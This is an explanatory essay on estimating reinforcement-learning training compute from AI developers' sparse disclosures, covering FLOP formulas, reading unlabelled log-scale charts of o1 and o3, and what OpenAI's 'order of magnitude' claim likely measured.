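# Interpreting closed developers' statements about reinforcement learning compute

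## What the companies disclosed and what an RL compute figure measures

Developers train a large language model in stages, starting with pretraining, historically the largest, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage, the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. RL compute is the computation used in this stage. It was a minor part of training compute until September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that had learned through RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI, xAI and other developers have since put far more computation into RL. But they keep their training recipes secret, and their only statements about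 the amount are a few charts, sentences and slides. Analysts have used these to estimate growth rates and absolute amounts and to make forecasts.

### Why RL consists largely of generating attempts

Engineers call one attempt at a task a rollout. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and AJ (2025) explain the training process through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1. The model receives a question, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer, and writes anywhere from a few to hundreds of solutions. Each solution earns a reward, mainly for being correct, though a developer can also reward things like formatting. The software then changes the model's weights to make the kinds of solutions that earned high rewards more likely, and the model moves on to new questions.

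Pretraining uses a fixed body of text. In RL, each update changes the model, so the old rollouts came from an earlier version and the developer has to keep generating new ones. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, identifies this repeated generation as a bottleneck that pretraining does not have.

Generation is also slow. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the weights from memory again for each token, so memory speed usually limits the rate and much of the chip's capacity for arithmetic goes unused. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollouts can take 70 per cent of the computational resources when solutions may run to 16,000 tokens. For a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), one round of rollouts typically lasts 15 to 20 minutes.

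### Units and the two formulas

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers. Training takes so many that analysts write the totals as powers of ten, where 1e25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1e23 and 1e25 are two orders of magnitude apart. A GPU-hour is one processor used for one hour, so it measures time rather than arithmetic. To convert GPU-hours to FLOP, an analyst needs the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, the share of that peak used for useful arithmetic during the run.

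An analyst who knows the hardware can use this formula:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Nvidia reported that the RL stage of its model Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 hours on H100 chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute behind AI models, assumed a peak of 1e15 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 30 per cent:

140,000 × 3,600 × 1e15 × 0.3 ≈ 1.5e23 FLOP

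Utilisation is the weak term because outsiders nearly always have to guess it. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumes 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and 5 to 20 per cent for RL, because generating text uses a chip less fully than training on it. With the RL range, the same GPU-hours come to between 2.5e22 and 1e23 FLOP. At the midpoints of the two ranges, a chip performs half as many operations in an hour of RL as in an hour of pretraining. So a company that calls the two stages equal in "compute" may mean equal time or equal operations, and the difference is about a factor of two.

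The other formula starts from the model:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning has 14 billion parameters, and its RL stage ran for 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 rollouts per problem. Epoch AI took 10,000 tokens as the length of an average rollout, a value it read off the middle of a graph, and arrived at about 460 million tokens:

6 × 14e9 × 4.6e8 ≈ 4e19 FLOP

The 6 comes from pretraining, where running a token through the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and computing how each weight should change takes about 4 more. In RL, the model first has to generate the token, which is a separate pass. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) therefore counts 2 FLOP per parameter for every token generated and 6 for every token in the update, including the prompt, or roughly 8 in total when the prompts are short. Some developers also run each rollout through a frozen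 copy of the original model to check how far the new model has drifted. This adds another 2, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses 10 for this case. With 8 or 10 in place of 6, Phi-4-reasoning's total would be 5e19 or 6e19 instead of 4e19.

The multiplier can also fall. If a developer discards half its rollouts before the update, generating each token contributes 2 and training contributes 3 on average, for a total of 5. These adjustments change an estimate by less than a factor of two, which is tolerable when the number of tokens is itself a guess. Using the full parameter count instead of the active parameters for a mixture-of-experts model can cause a larger error, because each token passes through only part of the network.

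On this arithmetic, generation accounts for 2 of every 8 FLOP, or a quarter, when the developer trains on every rollout, though it can take most of the time. The claim that "RL is mostly rollouts" therefore refers to GPU-hours and can be false for FLOP. Neither formula includes the compute used by a second model that does the scoring. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides RL compute into rollouts, weight updates and scoring, and recommends that papers publish the split along with the total.

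### Four quantities under one name

When a company speaks of "training compute", it may mean any of the following:

- the RL stage of the final run: the rollouts, scoring and updates that went into the released model, which is RL compute in the strict sense;
- all post-training, which adds supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) and RL on human preferences;
- the whole final run with pretraining included, or total training compute;
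- the whole development effort, with its experiments, failed runs and models that never reached the public.

A growth figure can differ greatly depending on whether it counts RL compute alone or all training compute. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and raises its RL compute from 1 unit to 10. Its RL compute has grown tenfold, while its total training compute has grown by about 9 per cent. The developer could truthfully report either figure as growth in training compute.

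Even the boundary between RL and the rest of post-training is unclear. Before their own RL began, Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning learned from reasoning chains written by DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, respectively. Epoch AI concedes that it is ambiguous whether such a stage counts as "reasoning training". Neither RL estimate includes the compute used to generate those chains.

A final training run costs far less than the whole development effort. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made this point in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, after commentators compared DeepSeek's $6 million training bill with the billions that US companies spend. He took the $6 million at face value as the cost of training one model, DeepSeek-V3, but argued that DeepSeek's spending as a company was not vastly different from that of the US laboratories, if reports of its 50,000 chips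 were right. Epoch AI later compared final runs with total research and development compute at three companies, among them the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final runs made up a minority of the spending at each. Epoch AI says it does not know how OpenAI measures training compute for its reasoning models.

### The statements, by date

A disclosure can give a ratio (one model's compute as a multiple of another's), a share (RL compute relative to pretraining or to the total) or an amount in FLOP, GPU-hours or dollars. Only an amount can be interpreted without another compute figure. To convert a ratio to FLOP, an analyst needs an anchor, meaning a model whose RL compute someone has already measured or estimated.

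The series starts with OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1. It contains two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a US school mathematics competition, one plotted against RL compute and the other against test-time compute, which a trained model uses to answer questions. Three months later OpenAI previewed o1's successor, o3, and OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese credited the improvement to more RL, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*. OpenAI gave a figure when it released o3 in April 2025, both in writing (OpenAI, 2025) and in the launch broadcast. Coconote's *OpenAI's New AI Models Overview* is a machine transcript of that broadcast.

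In May 2025 Dan Roberts, another OpenAI researcher, spoke at an event held by his former employer, the venture capital firm Sequoia. He showed a slide in which RL compute grew from nothing in GPT-4o to the dominant part of a future model's compute. According to a Chinese transcript, Roger's Note's *九年內實現AGI?* (2025), he called the drawing schematic but directionally right. Two months later Elon Musk's company xAI made the boldest claim, in its *Grok 4* (2025) and in a launch chart that showed the model's RL compute as about equal to its pretraining compute.

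| Date | Source | Statement | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI | o1's accuracy on AIME rises with RL compute, on a log-scale axis (equal distances stand for equal multiples) | Ratios between the plotted points |
| December 2024 | The Decoder | o3 outperforms o1 because of more RL | A direction only |
| January 2025 | Amodei | RL spending is "small for all players"; $1M instead of $0.1M buys huge gains | A rough amount in dollars, for no named model |
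| April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 took "an additional order of magnitude" in training compute | A ratio to o1 |
| May 2025 | Roger's Note | o1 added some RL compute to pretraining, o3 perhaps a little more, and future models will add much more | A share, drawn without a scale |
| July 2025 | xAI | Grok 4's RL ran "at pretraining scale", on over ten times the compute used previously | A share and a ratio |

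No row gives the FLOP or GPU-hours of a named model. xAI comes nearest because it also named its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, but it did not give the training time or utilisation that the hardware formula requires. Converting Amodei's dollar figures to GPU-hours requires an assumed price, and Epoch AI uses $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Epoch AI also could not tell whether he had particular models in mind or was offering a hypothetical, and he was presumably guessing about companies other than Anthropic.

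Four of the six statements accompanied a product announcement, Amodei was arguing for export controls on chips, and Roberts was speaking at an investor's event. Speakers in such settings can use a phrase like "pretraining scale" without giving it an exact meaning, so an analyst who treats it as a technical definition is assuming more precision than the speakers needed.

### Who relies on the estimates

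Better evidence exists for only a few models. Epoch AI says that leading developers have generally not disclosed how they make reasoning models, and names DeepSeek as the main exception. Amodei would say only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. Roberts outlined OpenAI's plan to raise $500 billion, put up buildings in Abilene, Texas, fill them with computers and train models there, but he gave no figure for the RL part.

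Benchmark scores cannot be used to infer the RL compute of o1 or o3, because a model can score well after a very small RL stage. Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning both post impressive results, but the estimates of their RL compute worked out above differ by more than three orders of magnitude. Part of the difference comes from the size of the models, and part from what they had already learned from other models' reasoning chains.

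Forecasters want the figure because the current level of RL compute determines how long it can keep growing fast. If RL compute rises tenfold every few months, as it apparently did between o1 and o3, it will soon catch up with the compute used in the largest training runs, which Epoch AI estimates is growing about fourfold a year. RL compute can then grow no faster than that. Growth would slow within a year or so if RL compute started less than three orders of magnitude below the largest runs, but would stay fast for considerably longer if the gap were five.

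Researchers can use the figures to distinguish gains due to extra compute from gains due to better algorithms and data. Epoch AI says that better algorithms and data may explain most of the progress in reasoning models up to o3, but nobody outside the companies can check this without the compute figures. The figures also matter to regulators because some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, attach duties to a model once its training compute passes a set number of FLOP, and a large enough RL stage could push a model over that threshold.

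## Recovering ratios from the unlabelled o1 charts

OpenAI's post announcing o1 includes two scatter plots, with train-time compute on the left and test-time compute on the right. In both, the vertical axis is pass@1 accuracy on AIME, the share of problems the model solves with one attempt at each. The horizontal axes use a log scale, and OpenAI left the numbers off them.

OpenAI writes that o1 gets consistently better with more RL, which it equates with "train-time compute", and with longer thinking at test time, and a caption describes the improvement as smooth. This wording indicates that the left axis measures RL compute, not total training compute. Total compute would also be hard to reconcile with the chart, because a small amount of RL barely changes the total, so the points would sit almost on top of one another. In *How far can reasoning models scale?*, Epoch AI considers total compute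 unlikely for OpenAI's later o3 chart on similar grounds.

Without numbers on the axis, an analyst can still work out how many times more compute one point took than another.

### Reading an axis that has no numbers

Since equal distances on a log scale stand for equal multiples, a point halfway between 1 and 10 stands for about 3.2, the square root of 10, and not for 5.5. The analyst needs only one length from the axis: the distance L that corresponds to a factor of ten. If two points are a distance d apart, then

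ratio = 10^(d/L)

The analyst can measure L from the tick marks. Charting software usually puts minor ticks at 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 9 times each power of ten, and on a log scale these get closer together towards the right. The gap from 1 to 2 takes up 30.1 per cent of L, the gap from 2 to 3 takes up 17.6 per cent, and the gap from 9 to 10 only 4.6 per cent, after which the pattern starts again with a wide gap. If the gaps on a chart do not shrink in these proportions, the analyst has misidentified the ticks or the scale.

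The original o1 panels apparently lack major tick marks at the powers of ten, which a later version of the chart, discussed below, includes. Without them, the widest gap runs from 9 to 20 and takes up 34.7 per cent of L. An analyst who mistakes it for the gap from 1 to 2 will make L about 15 per cent too long and read a true ratio of 100 as 54. Measuring from the first tick after one wide gap to the first tick after the next avoids this error, because those two ticks stand for 2 and 20.

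Here is an example with invented positions. The first tick after a wide gap is at pixel 160 and the first tick after the next wide gap is at pixel 360, so L is 200 pixels. Two data points are at pixels 150 and 440, which puts them 290 pixels apart:

10^(290/200) = 10^1.45 ≈ 28

The right-hand point represents about 28 times as much compute as the left-hand one. The effect of a measurement error of a few pixels on this ratio depends on the size of the image. The table assumes that the analyst mismeasures both lengths by three pixels, in the directions that distort the ratio most.

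| Image | Distance between points (pixels) | Length of a factor of ten (pixels) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, no error | 290 | 200 | 28 |
| Full size, errors of 3 pixels | 287 or 293 | 203 or 197 | 26 to 31 |
| Quarter size, no error | 72.5 | 50 | 28 |
| Quarter size, errors of 3 pixels | 69.5 or 75.5 | 53 or 47 | 20 to 40 |

On the full-size image the error is about a tenth, which is negligible next to the other uncertainties in this subject, but on a thumbnail it is large enough to matter. An error in L also affects the ratio more when the points are further apart, because the formula applies it once for every factor of ten between them. If the axis is long enough, measuring L across two cycles of ticks and halving the result cuts that error in half.

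### What Ord read from the two panels

In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford finds that the horizontal axis of each panel covers "almost exactly two orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100. Over that range, accuracy rises from about 33 to 66 per cent in the training panel and from roughly 20 to 80 per cent in the test-time panel.

Dividing by the two factors of ten gives slopes of 16.5 percentage points of accuracy for each tenfold increase in RL compute and 30 points for each tenfold increase in test-time compute. Ord describes the first slope as almost exactly half the second. His rounded figures give a ratio of 0.55, and misreading the charts by a point or two at each end would account for the difference. He uses this ratio to argue that RL compute raises accuracy less than test-time compute does.

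Ord uses 100 both for the range of the axis and for the ratio of compute that produced the gain in accuracy. These are the same only if the outermost points lie at the two ends of the axis. If the points covered less of the axis, the ratio between them would be smaller than 100 and the true slope would be steeper than 16.5 or 30.

### Why the panels cannot give an amount

Points that lie on a straight line on such a chart follow the equation

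y = a + b·log10(C)

where y is accuracy in per cent, C is compute, b is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, and a sets the height of the line. Now multiply every amount of compute by the same unknown constant k, so that C′ = kC. Substituting C = C′/k gives

y = (a − b·log10(k)) + b·log10(C′)

The slope is still b. Only the constant term has changed, and that change isn't visible on a chart whose horizontal axis has no numbers.

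With Ord's values for the training panel, two invented compute ranges give different equations for the same chart. If the leftmost point took 1e21 FLOP and the rightmost 1e23, the line is y = −313.5 + 16.5·log10(C). If they took 1e23 and 1e25, it is y = −346.5 + 16.5·log10(C), and the developer used a hundred times as much compute. (The large negative constants are the line's values at 1 FLOP, far outside the range where it applies.) Better measurement cannot help, because every value of k fits the points equally well.

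The ratios also don't depend on the unit, as long as the conversion rate was the same at every point. OpenAI may have plotted FLOP, GPU-hours or dollars, and switching between them would only change k. If utilisation drifted during training, however, the ratios in GPU-hours and in FLOP would differ somewhat.

An analyst also can't count upwards from the pre-RL model, because its RL compute was zero and a log axis has no zero. Setting the scale requires an anchor, and OpenAI's post doesn't provide one.

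In a comment on the copy of *How well does RL scale?* posted to the discussion forum LessWrong, a reader used the same algebra to object to one of Ord's explanations. Ord had written that RL's poor scaling fits with how little information it learns from, which per FLOP is less than a ten-thousandth of what pretraining receives. The reader replied that a constant factor of 10,000 only shifts a curve sideways, without changing its slope. For RL to have the shallower slope, its information efficiency would have to fall faster during training than pretraining's does. The objection is mathematically correct, but it removes only part of Ord's explanation for the slopes he measured and doesn't change the slopes themselves.

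### The later version with numbers

In November 2025 Ord reissued the essay as a preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, and added a second version of the two panels with major tick marks and relative numbers on the compute axes. He presents this version as confirming the factor of 100 that he had read from the unlabelled axes in October. In October he wrote that the o1 graph "almost certainly" showed a climb from 20 to 80 per cent with 100 times more test-time compute, but in the preprint he dropped "almost certainly".

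The origin of the numbered version is uncertain. Ord credits it to "OpenAI (2025)", but the two OpenAI entries for that year in his reference list, 2025a and 2025b, are the announcements of o3 and GPT-5. A plausible source is OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025), which covers how o1 and o3 perform in programming contests and includes a figure on how more RL training and more test-time compute improve performance in competitive mathematics. Ord's list does not include that paper, so the match is a guess.

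Assuming the numbers are OpenAI's own, they confirm Ord's estimate of the distance on the axis that represents a factor of ten, which is the step an outsider could most easily get wrong. They are not evidence from a second experiment, since Ord describes the chart as a version of the first one. They also leave k unknown, so the 1 on an axis running from 1 to 100 in relative units could stand for 1e21 FLOP or 1e23.

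### What a straight line means on a log scale

In both panels, accuracy rises by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, so each equal gain takes more compute than the last. Suppose the leftmost point of the training panel used one unit of compute. At 16.5 points per factor of ten, raising accuracy from 33 to 49.5 per cent takes 9 more units, and raising it again to 66 per cent takes another 90. The developer gets 1.8 points per unit in the first half of the panel and 0.18 in the second. If a unit of compute has a fixed price, returns per dollar also fall by a factor of ten, even though the plotted line is straight.

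Ord had warned about this in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought. He compares the o1 panels with the chart of Moore's law, on which the number of transistors per chip rises in a straight line from 1970 to 2020. The log scale on that chart's vertical axis makes exponential growth in transistors look steady, while the log scale on the o1 panels' horizontal axis does the same for an exponential rise in compute. Ord proposes the name "log-x charts" because the technical terms "linear-log" and "log-linear" are easy to mix up.

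He calls such charts very unusual, but they are less unusual in machine learning. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes earlier program-writing models, from 244 million to 137 billion parameters, whose performance also improved with the logarithm of their size. The shape alone is therefore not evidence that o1's training was unusually wasteful. A percentage point of accuracy may also be more valuable near the top of the scale, if the last problems to be solved are the ones users care about, so smaller gains there are not necessarily less valuable.

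The line must eventually flatten, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent. Ord takes both panels to show the middle of an S-shaped curve, which looks straight between about 20 and 80 per cent and flattens at either end. An analyst who extends the training line beyond the plotted points therefore assumes that the flattening has not begun.

The straight line also reveals little about how the model uses its extra thinking time. Ord compares the test-time panel with results from *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper in which models attempted the same problem up to thousands of times and the best answer was kept. Those curves also look straight on a log-x chart, even though the method is brute force. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, because otherwise OpenAI would hardly have needed so long to develop it, but he says the published data provide little evidence for this.

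### The two panels have separate scales

The panels' horizontal axes may not match, even though the panels are side by side and have the same vertical axis. Each panel has its own unknown constant, so a dot at 50 per cent on the left may represent far more compute than a dot at 50 per cent on the right.

The gap between training and test-time compute is probably very large, because a model is trained once but uses test-time compute for every answer. For example, the RL stage of Phi-4-reasoning took about 4e19 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate, with 10,000 tokens per rollout. Generating one answer of that length with a model of 14 billion parameters takes about 2 × 14e9 × 10,000 ≈ 2.8e14 FLOP. The RL stage therefore used over 100,000 times as much compute as one answer, even though it was a very small RL stage. OpenAI also does not specify whether its test-time axis counts the compute for one attempt,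 one problem or the whole exam.

An analyst can compare the slopes because they do not depend on either constant. One is 16.5 points per tenfold increase in one kind of compute, and the other is 30 points per tenfold increase in the other kind. The panels do not give enough information to support statements about position, such as "o1 needs more compute for training than for thinking to reach 50 per cent".

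Separate charts of different models have the same problem. If a developer made its training three times as efficient, its curve would shift left by a little under half the distance that represents a factor of ten. Outsiders could not see that shift on two unlabelled charts with separate scales. The Forethought essay therefore asks developers to plot old and new models together, over overlapping ranges of compute. It adds that a company that doesn't do this may prefer to keep readers from knowing how well its method scales.

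### What OpenAI left unstated about the points

Each dot in the training panel could be a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through one long run) or the end of a separate run with its own budget. OpenAI's statements suggest the dots are checkpoints, but aren't conclusive. Ahmed El-Kishky, who worked on o1, told an OpenAI Forum audience in October 2024 that performance improves "as we train more and more" and that the company could "just continue training with RL". The paper on competitive programming reports that "further training" raised o1's contest rating above that of the earlier o1-preview, and that OpenAI made a contest version of o1 by resuming RL from the o1 checkpoint.

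A forecaster needs the curve through separate runs to predict a model with ten times the compute, because a developer can adjust the design to fit each budget. A series of checkpoints shows only how one run improved with one set of design choices. The curve through separate runs could be steeper than the learning curve of a single run.

OpenAI also does not give the size of the model or models that produced the dots. "o1" was a family by then. The post reports results for o1-preview and o1, and at the October event OpenAI's Hongyu Ren described o1-mini as a smaller model that had gone through "the same high compute reinforcement learning process". If all the dots come from one model, size cancels out of the ratios. If not, part of each ratio reflects the larger model's higher compute per token, and the slope no longer measures the effect of more RL alone.

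The thinking time allowed in the training panel is also uncertain. ARC Prize points out in *OpenAI o1 Results* that when a model can use a variable amount of test-time compute, no single score is objective, because each score, including those in the training panel, depends on the compute allowed. OpenAI says that it evaluated o1 at the maximal test-time setting unless otherwise specified, yet the panel ends near 66 per cent on Ord's reading, while the table in the same post gives o1 74.4 per cent. Perhaps OpenAI used less thinking time for the panel, or plotted only points from earlier in training than the final model. The test-time panel ends at roughly 80 per cent, above the table's figure. An analyst therefore cannot assume that the last dot in either panel is the o1 in the table.

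Matching the table to the panels by accuracy does not work either. In the table, o1-preview scores 44.6 per cent, 29.8 points below o1. That gap corresponds to about 64 times more RL compute on the training slope, or about 10 times more thinking on the test-time slope. Without knowing how much each changed between the two models, an analyst cannot tell whether the gap reflects more RL compute, more thinking or a mixture of both. The 64-fold figure also requires extending the training line past its last point.

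Finally, OpenAI chose which points to show. It does not say how many checkpoints or runs it left out, whether any performed worse than the trend, or how much scores vary when the test is repeated. The post also gives two figures for GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy on AIME, 12 per cent in the text and 9.3 per cent in the table. A discrepancy of that size at one end of the training panel would change its slope by about 1.4 points per factor of ten, or 8 per cent, comparable to the effect of misplacing a few pixels on a full-size image.

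## Working out what grew tenfold between o1 and o3

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and compared its training with o1's in a written announcement and a launch video. In the announcement, OpenAI said it had "pushed an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". At about 18:45 in the video, the presenters showed a chart of AIME accuracy against compute, with points for both models. "Training compute" in the announcement could mean either RL compute or total training compute, and analysts had to infer which of the two the chart's axis measured.

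### What the presenters said aloud

Epoch AI and a trade reporter disagree about what the presenters said in the video. Epoch AI's caption to its copy of the chart says that they did not verbally clarify anything beyond what the graph shows. But the reporter, McKay, writes in *OpenAI Launches o3 and o4-mini, their Smartest and Most Capable Models* that OpenAI reported investing more than 10 times the training compute of o1. The written announcement doesn't include that figure and gives only the order of magnitude.

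The machine transcript on Coconote supports McKay. One presenter says that OpenAI used "more than 10 times the training compute" of o1 to produce o3, and that AIME accuracy kept rising as the company scaled up "compute on the x-axis". Someone then replies that OpenAI is following the path of the GPT series, which scaled pretraining, and now wants to show similar gains from more RL compute. The transcript doesn't label speakers, but the reply probably comes from a second person because it opens with "Yeah".

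Machine transcripts can get numbers wrong, and this one has "Amy" for AIME and "03" for o3. But two other reports support its wording. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on the models' "legitimately good and useful novel ideas" in the same words, and McKay's phrase about training compute matches almost word for word. Buntz (2025), in *OpenAI releases o3, a model that tops 99% of human competitors*, gives several of the same details, such as o3 making 600 tool calls in a row, but words the quotations differently and doesn't mention training compute. McKay may also have used an automatic transcript, so the two sources for "more than 10 times" could share an error. That seems unlikely, because the written announcement independently gives an order of magnitude.

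Epoch AI's caption is therefore wrong, but the mistake doesn't weaken its analysis. The remark about RL compute supports the conclusion Epoch AI reached from the chart alone.

The spoken and written figures are compatible. If OpenAI rounded to the nearest power of ten, "an order of magnitude" could describe any ratio from about 3.2 to 32, and "more than 10 times" narrows that to between 10 and about 32. Epoch AI reads the ratio on the chart as 10, so the true figure is probably not far above 10.

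### The numbers on the chart

Ord reads the chart as showing o1's training over three orders of magnitude of compute and o3's over one more. Accuracy rises from about 26 per cent at the start of o1's training to 88 per cent at the end of o3's. If o1's first point represents 1 unit of compute, o1 finishes at 1,000 units and o3 at 10,000. The step from the end of o1 to the end of o3 is a third as long on the axis as the span of o1's points, but it represents 9,000 more units, nine times o1's total.

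The ratio between o1 and o3 is meaningful here because they share an axis, but it would not be if they were on two separate unlabelled charts. An analyst can't line the new chart up with the September 2024 panel because, on Ord's reading, that panel covers only two orders of magnitude, and OpenAI used a different version of AIME for it.

### Why the axis almost certainly shows RL compute

Epoch AI has two arguments against reading the axis as total training compute, and both depend on the leftmost points.

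On that reading, the first version of o1 would have used a ten-thousandth of o3's total compute and still scored around 25 per cent on a contest that frontier models struggled with until late 2024. Ord puts o3's pretraining at about 1e25 FLOP, and a ten-thousandth of that is 1e21. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so 1e21 FLOP would train a 14-billion-parameter model on about 12 billion tokens, or less than one token per parameter. A model with so little training could barely write coherent text, so it could not solve a quarter of the contest's problems.

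OpenAI's results for GPT-4o suggest that the axis shows RL compute rather than total compute. GPT-4o was fully pretrained, yet both AIME scores OpenAI gives for it, 9.3 and 12 per cent, are less than half the score at the first o1 point. If the axis showed total compute, OpenAI would have beaten GPT-4o by a wide margin with a tiny fraction of a frontier model's training compute, and then apparently not used the method to make cheap models. If it shows RL compute, the first point is a fully pretrained model after a little RL, which would easily explain the higher score. The different versions of AIME make the comparison rough, but they are unlikely to account for a gap of this size.

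One possible objection is that a small model can do well on little compute by learning from a stronger model's reasoning. Epoch AI allows for something similar when it says its argument is strongest if the first point is a checkpoint of the full-sized o1. But even Microsoft's small Phi-4-reasoning took far more than 1e21 FLOP in total. Epoch AI estimates that the model's RL stage took 4e19 FLOP and says this is less than 0.01 per cent of its pretraining compute, which must therefore have been more than 4e23 FLOP.

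The other argument is that a chart of total compute would require OpenAI to have trained many versions of o1 with highly incomplete pretraining. This is persuasive, although developers do sometimes train a series of much smaller models. Dan Roberts of OpenAI gave an example in his talk at a Sequoia Capital event, published as the video *9 Years to AGI?* (2025). According to the transcript by Roger's Note, he showed a plot in which OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss (its error in predicting text) from far smaller experiments. However, OpenAI trained those small models separately to make a forecast. The launch chart shows contest scores for models that OpenAI calls o1 and o3, and small forecasting models would be too weak to score 25 per cent.

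The width of the axis supports the same conclusion without any assumption about how well small models perform. Suppose every o1 point includes the same completed pretraining, P, plus a growing amount of RL. The first point is then at least P, and the last, which is 1,000 times the first, is at least 1,000P. RL must account for at least 999P of that. If P is 1e25 FLOP, o1's RL would have taken about 1e28 FLOP, roughly a hundred times the 1e26 or so that Epoch AI gives for the largest training runs of any kind. This would also contradict Patel and AJ, who wrote in June 2025 that labs generally spend little on RL, especially compared with pretraining.

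This calculation applies to any fixed amount of compute that OpenAI used before the first point. If OpenAI counted supervised fine-tuning on the axis, for example, that stage made up at most a thousandth of o1's final figure. So the axis probably shows RL compute in the strict sense, or something close enough that the difference does not matter.

OpenAI's employees have also come close to saying so, both in the reply in the launch video and when Roberts told his audience that the training on the horizontal axis of the September 2024 panel was RL. Roberts was not talking about the o3 chart, but OpenAI used that later chart to show the same trend continuing.

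The written sentence probably refers to RL compute too. It appears under the heading "Continuing to scale reinforcement learning", and OpenAI introduces the extra order of magnitude by saying it was retracing the scaling path "this time in RL". The literal reading is also hard to reconcile with the chart. If o1's pretraining took 100 units and its RL took 1, a tenfold increase in the total would make 1,010 units. With the same pretraining, RL would have to grow from 1 unit to 910, but the chart shows it growing about tenfold.

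### FLOP, GPU-hours or dollars

OpenAI did not say what unit the tenfold increase was measured in, which matters if chips, utilisation or prices changed between the two models. RL was new at this scale, and OpenAI's engineers were presumably still making it more efficient.

Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI raised GPU utilisation from 10 to 20 per cent between o1 and o3. Each GPU-hour would then do twice as much arithmetic, so ten times the GPU-hours would mean 20 times the FLOP. If the tenfold figure was in FLOP, OpenAI would have needed only five times the GPU-hours. Similarly, if the price of a GPU-hour fell from $3 to $1.50, ten times the spending would buy 20 times the GPU-hours.

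A change in number format could matter as well. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's H100 chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Nvidia used 8-bit numbers to generate the rollouts for Llama-Nemotron Ultra and 16-bit ones to update its weights. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which formats it used for o1 or o3.

Tool use could shift the figure in the opposite direction. The launch presenters said OpenAI had trained o3 to use tools, which it had not done with its earlier reasoning models. Patel and AJ point out that a slow environment (the software in which the model acts and gets feedback) leaves the model waiting between steps, and that most environments run on servers without GPUs. Unless the developer fills the gaps with other rollouts, GPU-hours rise without a matching increase in FLOP.

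### A different base model or longer rollouts

Even if the unit were FLOP, "ten times" would not mean ten times as much practice. With short prompts and every rollout used in the update, RL compute is roughly

8 × active parameters × rollouts × tokens per rollout

so the tenfold ratio is the product of three ratios, and OpenAI has published none of them. The figures in this table are invented, and every row gives the same result.

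| What changed | Active parameters | Number of rollouts | Tokens per rollout | RL compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts only | 1× | 10× | 1× | 10× |
| More and longer attempts | 1× | 2× | 5× | 10× |
| Longer attempts only | 1× | 1× | 10× | 10× |
| Larger base model, with more and longer attempts | 2× | 2× | 2.5× | 10× |

In the first row, o3 made ten times as many attempts as o1, and in the third it made no more than o1. A researcher asking how quickly developers are running out of suitable training problems would draw opposite conclusions from the two rows, although both involve the same compute.

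Longer rollouts very likely account for part of the growth. Brown (2026), an OpenAI researcher, says in the lecture slides *RL for LLMs* that o1 operated over seconds and o3 over minutes. The slides also show that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers got longer during RL as its accuracy rose. In the launch video, a presenter describes how o3 fixed a software bug using 22 interactions with a virtual machine and 16,000 tokens, and calls this one of the shorter examples. The average was 37 interactions.

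In its written sentence, OpenAI claims two tenfold increases, one in training compute and one in inference-time reasoning. If training rollouts also became ten times longer, their length alone would explain the growth in RL compute. But tenfold is more an upper limit on the growth in rollout length than a likely value. OpenAI says in the same announcement that o3 typically answers in under a minute and outperforms o1 at equal latency and cost, so the second increase probably describes how far OpenAI extended o3's reasoning in tests, not the usual length of its reasoning.

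There is little evidence about which base models OpenAI used. Patel and AJ say that OpenAI made o1 by running RL on GPT-4o. The developer Simon Willison lists a training cut-off of 31 May 2024 for o3, the same as for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. These models may share a base model, or OpenAI may have added the same recent data to different ones. OpenAI's system card for o3 describes large-scale RL on chains of thought but doesn't name a base model or give a compute figure.

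Prices are weak evidence that o3 was not much larger than o1. Willison gives o3's price as $40 per million output tokens and o1's as $60. A model with several times as many active parameters would normally cost more to run, though OpenAI may have reduced that cost in other ways or accepted a smaller margin.

If o3 did have a new base model, OpenAI also used compute for more pretraining. The ratio of o3's total training compute to o1's would then depend on the size of that pretraining run as well as on the RL, and even someone who knew exactly how much RL o1 had received could not convert the tenfold figure into a total.

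### Experiments and failed runs

Epoch AI points out that developers may have to run many experiments in parallel to find out which problems and rewards work. OpenAI has not said whether its tenfold figure includes the compute used for these experiments.

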